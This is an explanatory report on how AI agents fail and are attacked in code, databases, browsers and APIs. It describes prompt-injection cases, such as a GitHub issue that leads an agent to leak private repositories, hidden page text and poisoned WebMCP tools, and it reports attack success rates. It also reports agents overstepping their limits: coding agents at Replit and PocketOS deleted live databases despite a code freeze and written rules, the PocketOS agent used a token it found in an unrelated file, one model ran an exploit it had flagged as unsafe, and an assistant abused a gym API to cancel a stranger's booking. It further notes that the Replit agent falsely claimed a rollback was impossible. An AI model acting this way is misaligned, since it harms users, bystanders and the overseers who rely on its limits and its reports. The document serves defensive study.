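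Censys sorted the services it found in April by the names of their tools. It found 1,056 that offered database queries and 687 that offered control of a computer, for example by running commands. It placed 485 services in finance, 322 in civic and government services, and 12 in logistics and shipping. Of the finance services, 411 dealt with trading and market data, mostly read-only, and only nine processed payments. The civic count probably reflects one project, because Censys also found 319 regional copies of the "Civic Agent Network". Censys ran none of the tools, so it could not tell which databases held real data.

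### Whether more tools mean more weaknesses

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a September census of 14,353 servers listed in a registry. Automated checks flagged a serious problem in 11.1% of them, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. If the share of flawed servers stayed the same, ten times as many servers would mean ten times as many flawed ones. The most common problem was that servers accepted connections too freely, for example because their login was switched off. The census found no cases of tool poisoning, in which someone hides hostile instructions in a tool's description.

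Among servers that declared an outdated connection method, 44.2% had a serious problem, compared with 12.3% of those using its replacement. The census treats the old method as a sign of older, less maintained code. New, well-maintained servers could therefore increase the number of tools while lowering the proportion of servers with serious problems. Counting duplicate servers also overstates what agents can do, because a hundredth calendar server adds little to what the first one offers, and a server that nobody installs adds nothing.

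An MCP server's location matters as much as its quality. Many run on the user's own computer, where, as Padilla notes, other machines on the internet cannot reach them. Scans therefore miss these servers, but a hostile web page or email can still reach them through the agent. Download figures include some of them but do not show whether the agent using a server also reads content from strangers. Counting these paths requires knowing both which servers an agent uses and whether it reads such content, and neither the scans nor the tool counts record the two together.

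## How do agents fail in code and databases?

Coding agents routinely read text from strangers, and they hold credentials that can change software other people run. Security researchers have shown several times that an outsider can exploit this combination. Agents have also done serious damage with no outsider involved, deleting databases at two companies.

### What a coding agent reads and what it holds

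Most software is kept in repositories, project folders that also store a history of every change. Anyone can read a public repository on GitHub, and normally anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Projects also depend on packages, code that other people publish for reuse. An agent has to read an issue to fix the bug it describes, and a pull request to review it. To add a feature, it may read the code and documentation of a package that its user has never looked at.

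The same agent needs to run commands, edit files and send changes back to GitHub. It often uses the developer's own login, which may give access to private repositories as well as public ones. Some agents can also reach the build system, which turns source code into a finished program and releases it. A hostile change there can spread to everyone who installs the next version. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of supply chain attack among an attacker's likely aims. The planted flaw may take effect only in other projects that use the repository's code.

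Open-source projects can't shut strangers out, because they rely on outsiders to report and fix bugs. A company with only private repositories is less exposed, though most of the packages it uses still come from outside.

### From a public issue to private data

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack that uses a public issue to expose private data through GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones containing personal information. They then posted instructions for AI agents in an issue on the public repository.

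Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in the public repository. The model fetched the issues and followed the planted instructions. It read the private repositories and posted what it found in a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

The user had asked the agent to look at one public repository, but the agent's credential also covered the private ones. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works on the user's account and that the attack used no bug in it. Nobody had tampered with the tools either. The weakness was the combination of access that Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* identifies as the lethal trifecta.

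Claude Desktop, the app in the demonstration, asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. An attentive user would have had a fair chance of stopping this attack, because reading public issues doesn't require opening a private repository. The researchers attacked only their own demonstration account, so their work is not evidence that anyone has lost data this way.

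Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching its server, and proposes a rule that confines an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have blocked the first request for a private repository in the demonstration, but it would be awkward for a developer whose program spans several repositories. A token that gave access only to the public repository would also have stopped the leak, and GitHub would have enforced the limit. Invariant Labs considers such tokens too rigid for agents, but it also has an interest in promoting its own, more flexible control.

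### Tests of two proprietary agents

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two proprietary agent products in 2025 and found serious weaknesses in both. A company can still restrict an agent built for one job more tightly than a general assistant with a broad login, and it may review the agent's code more strictly than an open-source project does.

One was an assistant that diagnoses and repairs bugs reported on GitHub. A developer tags an issue to ask for help. The assistant copies the repository to its own server, where one or more agents look for the cause, and a separate step chooses the best diagnosis. If the developer has switched on editing, agents then write a patch for the developer to review.

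Someone with permission only to open an issue could influence the assistant's patch. The assistant compared the error described in the issue with the code, and when the two didn't match, it often treated the issue as correct. A made-up error report could therefore lead it to write a harmful fix. The assistant also posted detailed replies when an attack failed, so attackers could practise on their own repository before trying someone else's.

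The assistant's developers relied on the tag as a safeguard, telling the testers that users who tag an issue are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." But GitHub's formatting lets a writer include text that does not appear on the displayed page, and the assistant read the unformatted original, so users could be consenting to instructions they could not see. Reviewing the finished patch is a better check because the developer can at least read the code, but by then the assistant has already run commands on its server.

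Those commands had to come from an approved list, which left out obviously destructive ones. Some approved commands have little-known features that start other programs, and the testers used these to run code of their choice. They could connect to the internet from the assistant's server and reach cloud storage that held copies of other subscribed repositories. An issue filed by a stranger on one project could therefore have exposed another project's code. Monitoring did not flag the activity because it came from a trusted internal service.

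The other product was a platform on which customers build chatbot agents and give them tools, including ones the customers write in Python. The attacker in this case would be a customer. When the testers asked for code that would give them control of the server's command line, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging screen also let customers run code without involving the model.

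All this code ran in a container, which is meant to keep programs on a shared machine apart. This container had unrestricted internet access and held certificates and the addresses of internal services. It also kept files from earlier sessions, so one customer might have found another's data. A more cautious model would not have closed these gaps. Any service that runs customers' code has to isolate it, with or without an agent.

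Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are. The testers had access to the bug-fixing assistant's source code, which they think saved time but was not necessary. That assistant used open models, and a stronger model might have resisted more of the hostile text, but it would still have had the same command tool and access to storage.

To see whether agents had become safer since, Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an influential open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had several layers of defence, including containers for its tools and lists of approved users. However, its main session ran outside any container by default and typically had all the user's privileges, so a hijacked agent could in theory switch off its own protections. The permission rules had also become so intricate that users were likely to set some incorrectly.

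### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

The best-known database losses involved no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and according to SaaStr he warned it eleven times in capital letters. Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day of the project, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database.

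Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July in a post reproduced by NDTV (2025) and called it "unacceptable". The details, however, rest mainly on Lemkin's posts. The Stack (2025) points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubts that such a new experiment counts as a production system. Even the usual count of lost records, 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, appeared in the agent's own reply to Lemkin, according to Tom's Hardware. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the incident to 18 July, the day Lemkin posted about it.

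The data was recovered, but accounts differ on who recovered it. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin did it himself after the agent told him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) would not work. A Fast Company article quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The Stack found the rollback function described in Replit's introductory documentation. According to SaaStr, the agent could not consult that documentation.

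Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, but this freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent could still write to the database. His team had not realised that testing and live use shared a single database. To enforce the freeze, Replit would have had to remove the agent's write access during it, and SaaStr maintains that the platform offered no way to do that.

### PocketOS, April 2026

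PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. Most of what outsiders know about the agent's actions comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane.

The agent was working in staging, a test version of the service, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one API request, which deleted the live database in nine seconds, apparently along with the backups in the same volume.

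The most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers were missing from its database but remained in the payment system, which was still billing them.

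The agent's task concerned staging, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane had also written safety rules into the project's configuration. However, the token allowed its holder to delete live storage, and Railway's API required no further confirmation. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the hosting company's account, which is that the API treated the request like one from any script with a valid token.

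Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens for one workspace or one project, which users can narrow further to one environment, such as staging. He concedes that the process for creating tokens steered users towards the broadest kind. A token confined to staging should have prevented this deletion. But these tokens limit only where their holder can act, not which actions it can take, so they do not resolve Crane's complaint that a token for managing domains could also delete storage.

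Railway did recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Other summaries differ:

- AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the date as 24 April and mentions the recovery.
- OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry listed under 27 April, records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery.
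- TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* has the agent working on live infrastructure, where Crane places it in staging.

The thirty-hour figure probably comes from Crane's post, where it refers to how long he had been waiting to learn whether Railway could recover the data. His customers were already working again from the old backup, with large gaps, and the full recovery came later. The disagreement over staging is partly about wording, because the task was in staging but the token gave access to live systems.

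Crane's account warrants some caution because he was angry with both Cursor and Railway when he wrote it. But Railway's account agrees with his on the main facts, that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Why a confession is not evidence of cause

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this reply as a written confession. Replit's agent gave Lemkin a similar account, saying it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty.

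A language model produces such a reply like any other, by continuing the conversation, which here contains the rules, the commands and a question from an upset user. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation, whatever led to the deletion. The reply may describe the commands correctly, because they are in the text. It is much weaker evidence of why the model chose them, and words like "guessed" and "panicked" may not describe anything that happened inside the model.

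The Replit agent also claimed that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin could test that claim, and it was false. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

An action log is better evidence because it shows what the agent read before it made the call. The hosting company's records can show which token the agent used and what that token allowed. To find out whether a different rule would have prevented the deletion, an engineer could recreate the task in a test account and run it many times with each version of the rule.

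### Separate systems, narrow tokens, delayed deletion and backups

Clearer instructions would have been a weak remedy, since both agents already had instructions that should have ruled out the deletions. Replit instead began to give each app separate databases for development and live use, and restricted the agent to the development one by default. According to Replit's later documentation, publishing an app applies changes in the structure of the development database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. An agent's mistake in development could therefore still remove live data, but only after someone publishes the app.

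Systems that look separate may also be connected. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a Claude Code agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test copy contained 614 links to folders of live files. While clearing out an old copy, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files. This account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

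*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had confused a live database with a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Newer models evidently still make such mistakes, but it is harder to tell whether the mistakes are becoming rarer. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many agents were at work.

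Narrow tokens help only if every token the agent can find is narrow. PocketOS had issued the domain token for a different task but left it in a file that the agent could read. Railway now steers users towards its MCP server, where they log in through a browser and choose which projects an agent may reach, so no token needs to stay on the computer. An agent may still find an old token in a file, bypass the server and call the API directly, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

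If Railway's API had delayed deletion, the PocketOS incident would probably have been a brief interruption. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but not those deleted through its API. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS. In the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Anyone who used the API faced this risk, with or without an agent.

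Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane alerted the company within ten minutes of the deletion, so the delay would have given him ample time to undo it. A delay is less useful when an agent overwrites good records with wrong ones, because people may not notice for weeks.

Crane also wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. One of his suggestions is to require typing the name of the volume, but this would do little to stop an agent that can look the name up. A text message to a person's phone would work better, as long as the agent cannot read it.

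A backup protects against a misused credential only if that credential cannot delete the backup. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume would delete the backups stored with it. Abdelwahab writes that in this case the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies off-site for disaster recovery. PocketOS could not see those copies or restore from them itself. A nightly copy kept with another provider, under a login the agent could not find, would have limited PocketOS's loss to about a day's data, regardless of what Railway could recover.

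### Whether agents should read untrusted code

A hijacked agent can run an attacker's program, and backups and delayed deletion do not prevent this. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, demonstrated such an attack in "Friendly Fire", published in July 2026. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked coding agents to check other people's code for security problems, a job AI companies advertise them for. Hostile instructions in the material led the agents to run the attacker's code on the user's machine. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in modes where the agent approves its own commands.

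The AI Now Institute advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. The advice also covers agents whose output informs decisions about security or safety. The institute doubts that human oversight is enough, because people under time pressure tend to approve whatever the agent proposes. It also expects that limiting an agent's autonomy will not fully solve the problem, and recommends keeping agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

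The demonstration supports only part of this advice. It shows that an attack is possible when an agent approves its own commands, but not how often the attack would succeed or how well it would work against a user who reviews each command. There is other evidence that human review may be unreliable, such as the hidden text in the IBM tests and the users who choose "Always Allow". The institute believes, and David C suspects, that no change to the model can fix the flaw within current designs.

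Taken literally, the advice would rule out most coding agents, since they routinely read strangers' packages and run code to test it. Those who favor limited use also assume that an agent may run hostile code, but they try to make this harmless. Eykholt and colleagues recommend an isolated environment with few privileges, no leftover secrets and network access only to approved addresses. An attacker's program would then have little to steal, and the user could discard the environment afterwards. After its own loss, SaaStr reached a less technical compromise of using these tools for prototypes and non-critical applications, and keeping traditional development practices for systems the business depends on.

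How far to accept that compromise depends largely on how reliable the isolation is. Both products in the IBM tests used containers, and the testers got past the intended limits of both. The containers lacked basic precautions such as restrictions on outgoing connections, so the results are better evidence that companies neglect isolation than that good isolation fails.

Even perfect isolation does not answer one of the institute's objections, which is that a hostile package may contain text that leads the agent to report the package as safe. If the agent reports a flaw, a person can check the relevant line of code, but if it reports none, there is no specific line to check. An isolated agent is therefore more useful for finding problems in untrusted code than for certifying that there are none.

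## What goes wrong when an agent uses a browser?

Web browsers run code from untrusted websites, which is usually safe because the browser isolates each website from the others. An agent inside the browser can read pages from many sites and act on all of them. A hostile page that hijacks the agent can therefore use it to reach other sites that the browser blocks the page from reading directly.

### How browsers keep websites apart

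When a customer logs in to a bank, the bank's site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests to the bank, so the customer does not have to log in again for every page. Without further protection, a script on any other site could request the account page, and the bank would answer as if the customer had asked.

The same-origin policy stops a script from reading replies from other origins unless those sites permit it. An origin is roughly one website, identified by its protocol, host name and port. The policy does not block every request, so a hostile page can still trigger an action in a session that the user has left open. This attack is called cross-site request forgery, and many websites prevent it by requiring a secret value that the hostile page cannot read.

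A browser agent can read a forum and then the user's mailbox, just as the user could, and the browser has no grounds to block either step. But text from both sites ends up in one model's context, and Ye and colleagues found that models are poor at tracking who wrote what. An instruction on the forum may then lead the agent to fetch something from the mailbox. If the instruction leads the agent to the user's bank instead, the bank receives the customer's own cookie, which does not show whether a person or an agent sent the request.

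Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. According to Playtech's *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine*, the user asked for a summary of a Reddit post, where a comment contained hidden instructions for the agent to find the email address on the user's Perplexity account, trigger a one-time code and open Gmail. The same-origin policy had nothing to block because no script on Reddit read data from another site.

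University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with agents in late January and early February 2026. In four of them, text on one page could make the agent read another site's data, according to Darinor's company blog post *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

### Four flows into and out of the agent's context

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a January 2026 analysis by the security company Trail of Bits, treats the agent's context, each website the user visits, and the wider internet as separate zones. It also counts the servers that run the model as a zone, because data in the context usually goes there. The analysis identifies four ways that an agent's tools can move data between zones.

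| Name | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the wider internet into the context | Opening a stranger's web page or PDF |
| CTX_IN | From the user's websites into the context | Reading the user's email or browsing history |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the context into the user's websites | Logging the user in to a site |
| CTX_OUT | From the context to the wider internet | Opening a web address |

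INJECTION alone lets an attacker mislead the user. For example, the researchers made an agent falsely claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. If the agent can also open web addresses (CTX_OUT), the attacker can make it send out the chat's contents. CTX_IN makes this much worse, because the agent can first fetch private data from any site where the user is logged in.

These three flows correspond to Willison's lethal trifecta. REV_CTX_IN covers attacks that the trifecta leaves out, in which the attacker changes the user's sessions without stealing anything at first. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent to summarize a page, and the agent silently logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled. A user who did not notice might then type private information into that account.

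CTX_OUT is difficult to block because a request can carry data in its address. Trail of Bits got information out through requests that the agents' restrictions allowed, including ordinary web searches. The company showed that attackers can combine these flows in real products, but gave no success rates. It did not name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

### Text that the software mistakes for the user's

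*Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers*, by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, describes several other ways for hostile text to reach the model. One is to hide it in an image, in writing too faint for a person to notice. When the user takes a screenshot and asks Comet about it, the software extracts the writing and the assistant may follow it. Some browsers also send a page's visible text to the model whenever the user asks the assistant to go to that page, so a hostile instruction can reach the agent even if the user never asks for a summary.

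Other weaknesses arise because the browser treats an outsider's text as the user's own. Atlas, OpenAI's browser, has a single box for web addresses and commands. If a user pastes a malformed address that contains instructions, the browser may treat it as a command because it cannot open it as a page. A link to Comet can also contain a complete request, which the assistant handles as if the user had typed it. Labelling web content as untrusted would not stop either attack, because the software has already attributed the text to the user. Ordinary programming could prevent such attacks, for example by making the browser report an error when an address does not work.

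Olejnik also describes an attack in which a hostile page uses cross-site request forgery, an older web attack, to plant a note in ChatGPT's memory through the user's logged-in session. ChatGPT loads the note in later chats on every device until the user finds and deletes it, so the attack can take effect after the user has left the page.

### Tools that a web page supplies

WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visiting agent. For instance, an online shop could offer a checkout tool so the agent doesn't have to find and click the right buttons. The site can change its tools during the visit, which is the subject of *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

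The attacker in the study controls a script that a legitimate website loads from another company, such as an advertising supplier. The script can replace one of the site's tools with a hostile tool of the same name. It can also add a new tool with a misleading description, such as one that presents it as a required step before sending an email.

Lee and colleagues tried both approaches on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were searching a knowledge base, sending a sales report, paying for a shopping basket and updating a graphics driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the hostile tool and data from the task reached the attacker.

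| Manipulation | Attack success | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a tool during the session | 94% | 18% |
| Registering a false tool before the real one | 100% | 17% |
| Describing a hostile tool as a required step | 59% | 81% |
| Burying that instruction in a very long description | 36% | 85% |
| Combining manipulation of the tool list with a misleading description | 61% | 85% |

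Misleading descriptions succeeded less often but usually left the user's task intact, so the user would have less reason to suspect anything. Hijacking was easier to notice, partly because of how the researchers built their false tools. A real attacker could return a plausible result and let the agent continue.

A tool's supplier can also mark it as read-only, but this is only the supplier's claim and does not prevent the tool from sending data out. In one experiment, the mark alone led agents to call a hostile tool in 87% of runs on average, but in a wider set of tasks, a tool with the mark succeeded in only 6%. The effect seems to depend on the tool's name and the task.

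Two simple rules reduced all five success rates to zero. One rejected a second tool with the same name from a different origin, and the other limited what data an outside company's tool could receive. The agents still called the target tool in most attempts, but the attacker got nothing, so the protection did not depend on the model recognising the attack. However, Lee and colleagues used a substitute for Chrome's version of WebMCP and simulated the enforcement of the rules, so the results may differ in a real browser.

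A hostile script can already read the page it runs on and much of what the user types there. WebMCP also lets it request information the agent has learned elsewhere. For example, a shop's advertising script cannot read the user's mailbox, but an agent that has just read the mailbox might pass some of its contents to a tool the script provides.

### How often attacks on browser agents succeed

Published attack success rates for 2026 range from zero to over 90%. Much of the difference comes from the number of attempts, whether the attacker can learn from failure, and which defenses protect the model.

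*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections that a working browser agent had encountered on real websites and tried them on seven models, using 1,024 tasks. If an injection failed, other models examined what had happened and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reported a separate adaptive test, with 129 browser scenarios and ten attempts on each. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, whose buttons led to an attacker's page or file. The attacker could revise each pop-up over ten rounds.

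| Test | Model | Attempts | Added defences | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Up to 64 per task | None | 65% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Up to 64 per task | None | 31% of tasks |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | None | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 per scenario | None | 0.93% of attempts, 9 of 129 scenarios |
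| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | Auto mode | 0 of 129 scenarios |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Up to 10 rounds per page | 11, tested separately | 92% of runs on average |

Two of these tests included Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks succeeded in 7% of scenarios in one and on 31% of tasks in Chen's, which gave the attacker more attempts and also counted attacks that only changed the agent's answer. Those attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 41% of tasks, while attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded on 8%. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. It is evidently easier to make these agents mislead their users than to make them act.

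The 92% figure is due more to the weakness of a small open model than to adaptive attackers. Without any defence, 89% of the original pop-ups succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B, and most of the defences barely changed that. Adapting the attacks raised the average success rate across the eleven defences from about 81% to 92%. Adaptation had the largest effect against SnapGuard, a detector that had held the original attacks to 16%. The revised pop-ups succeeded in 81% of runs.

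Anthropic has the best published result, with zero failures in 129 scenarios. Its auto mode adds one layer that looks for hostile text in what the agent reads and another that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats the result as a possible breakthrough. However, Anthropic chose the scenarios itself, and the result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection attacks are unlikely ever to disappear completely, as Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* reports.

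Some newer models resist attacks better than their predecessors, but more capable models are not always more resistant. In the same Anthropic test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, compared with 3.70% for its successor. The rate was 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5, which is more powerful than Sonnet 5. Earlier results came from different tests. Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 1.4% of attempts with safeguards and 8.0% without. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers got past Claude Opus 4.6's safeguards on a graphical interface in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt.

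### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

Attempts to attack an agent are not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If they were independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt would give an attacker about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success in 100 attempts. Anthropic tested 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, and 3.70% of the attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded at least once in about 40 scenarios, or 31%. The actual attempts succeeded in only 11, where they worked more than four times out of ten on average. Further attempts on the other 118 might have achieved little.

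An attacker who learns from failure can do better than predicted by the formula, which assumes independent attempts. In Chen's test, unrevised injections against GPT-5.5 succeeded on 0.49% of tasks. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed on about 27% of tasks, but revised injections succeeded on 65%. Against Sonnet 5, the starting rate was 2.05%, which implies 73%, but revised injections succeeded on only 31%. The formula's prediction was off by more than a factor of two for both models, too low for GPT-5.5 and too high for Sonnet 5.

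If 10,000 agents read a hostile page and the average success rate is 1%, the attacker can expect 100 hijackings, whether or not the agents fail independently. The hijackings may all happen on the same day, though, since wording that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others.

### Injection on live websites

People have been planting instructions for agents on real websites. The best evidence comes from Chen's study, several of whose authors work at Perplexity. The researchers collected about 1.15 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026 and that a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. After removing duplicates, they had three language models judge each page twice. Of the remaining pages, 58,036 (5.3%) received at least four of six votes for "injection".

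That is not the share of the web that contains injections, because the researchers selected suspicious pages. Some of the 58,036 may also be false alarms. One of the three judges, GPT-5.5, flagged about a fifth of harmless pages when tested alone, but the four-vote requirement should have removed many such errors. Even so, tens of thousands of pages are too many to dismiss as researchers' demonstrations.

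Most of these injections appear weak. Injections that Chen and colleagues replayed unchanged succeeded on only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. The count does not measure how many users lost anything.

ilSoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco* reports that Google found 32% more malicious injection content in public web archives between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the starting level, this gives a direction but not a scale. The same article dates the first large-scale attacks seen by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, to late 2025. Some of them tried to get advertisements past automated checks, so browser users were not the only targets.

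### What the defences cost the user

A vendor can run the agent in a separate browser session where the user is not logged in to anything. A hijacked agent then cannot read the user's mailbox or act in the user's accounts. Trail of Bits recommends this as a short-term measure, but working without logins removes much of the reason for having a browser agent. The user could log in inside the separate session when a task requires it, but this is inconvenient and exposes that account until the session ends. The separate session also does not prevent false answers or leaks from the chat.

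Site limits are more flexible. Under Trail of Bits' proposed extension of the same-origin policy, an agent that has read nothing from the web or from files can send requests freely. Once it has read one site, it can contact only that site. After reading two, it can't send any requests, because nobody can tell which site influenced it. An agent could still reorder groceries from one shop, but it couldn't compare prices at two shops and then buy from the cheaper one.

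The rule also does little against attacks within one site, which are possible on any site that shows users each other's writing. Trail of Bits sent a hostile direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent collected the names of contacts or parts of other messages. The attacker could receive these through Instagram's chat, without the agent visiting another site.

Asking the user to confirm purchases lets the agent work across sites, but the user must be there at the end. It also covers only the actions the vendor thought to include. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes tests of Atlas that the security company Zenity presented in August 2026. Hidden instructions on a newsletter page made the agent message all of the user's WhatsApp contacts, an action that involved no purchase.

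In another test, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing an order on Amazon. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to finish the purchase, and Rufus did. A server-side check at Amazon that required the customer's approval for every order from an assistant would have covered orders from both Atlas and Rufus. Zenity still found Atlas the best protected of the products it tested, and OpenAI says it has strengthened the browser since receiving the findings in January.

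Detectors require the least effort from users until they raise a false alarm. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages when it read their HTML. If errors were independent, a task that opened twenty such pages would have a 24% chance of at least one false alarm. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general model in their comparison, flagged about 14% of harmless pages. The test pages contained legitimate instructions that are easy to mistake for attacks, so everyday browsing might cause fewer false alarms.

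A separate detector is still useful, because models often follow injections that they can recognise. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models and found that, in 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked to check it. But making a detector stricter can make it unusable. Zhang and colleagues retrained one on their own pop-ups and cut the original attacks' success rate against browser agents from 87% to zero. The retrained detector also flagged 77% of harmless pop-ups, so users would have to overrule it to get past most ordinary notices.

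## What goes wrong when agents call APIs?

An agent that calls an API sends its request straight to the server, whereas a browser agent first has to find the right button on a web page. Calling the API is faster and more reliable, but it also bypasses any rule that exists only on the web page. Whether a bad request succeeds then depends on what the server checks.

### Who is calling, and what they may do

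An API request usually names an action and its target, such as "cancel booking 4127", and carries a credential. Before complying, the server should check who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may take that action on that target (authorisation). For example, authentication might establish that the credential is valid and belongs to a gym member called Andrew. Members may cancel only their own bookings, so the server should then check that booking 4127 is his.

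A programmer can easily forget to check who owns the booking, because the mistake doesn't show in the app. Andrew sees only his own bookings there, so he has no button for cancelling anyone else's. The missing check, which security researchers call broken object-level authorisation, makes no difference until somebody sends a request with a different booking number.

It was also one of the nine attack scenarios that Palo Alto Networks tried on its investment assistant. For the other eight, the researchers recommend stricter instructions for the agent and filters on what it reads, sometimes with other measures. For this one, they recommend only scanning the tool for the flaw. Better instructions might make an agent less likely to send the wrong number, but the server would still accept it from anyone else.

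### The gym's waiting list

ABC News in Australia reported the gym-booking case on 10 August 2026, and later accounts draw on its report. The user, Andrew, was running the personal assistant OpenClaw on one of Anthropic's Claude models. Willison (2026) says the model was Opus 4.6, but OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that the exact model had not been specified.

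Andrew first asked the agent for a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent found that it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the website showed the limit but the underlying system did not enforce it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent made such bookings, while Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* says it only offered to.

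Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent found that the API did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person in first place, and the cancellation went through. According to the agent's message, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that moved Andrew from fourth to third. IBTimes UK reports that he took first place, which is probably wrong.

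Andrew asked the agent to put the stranger back, but it could not. Men's Fitness reports that the software checked permission when someone made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but apparently not when someone cancelled. The agent could therefore remove the stranger without their permission, but needed it to add them back.

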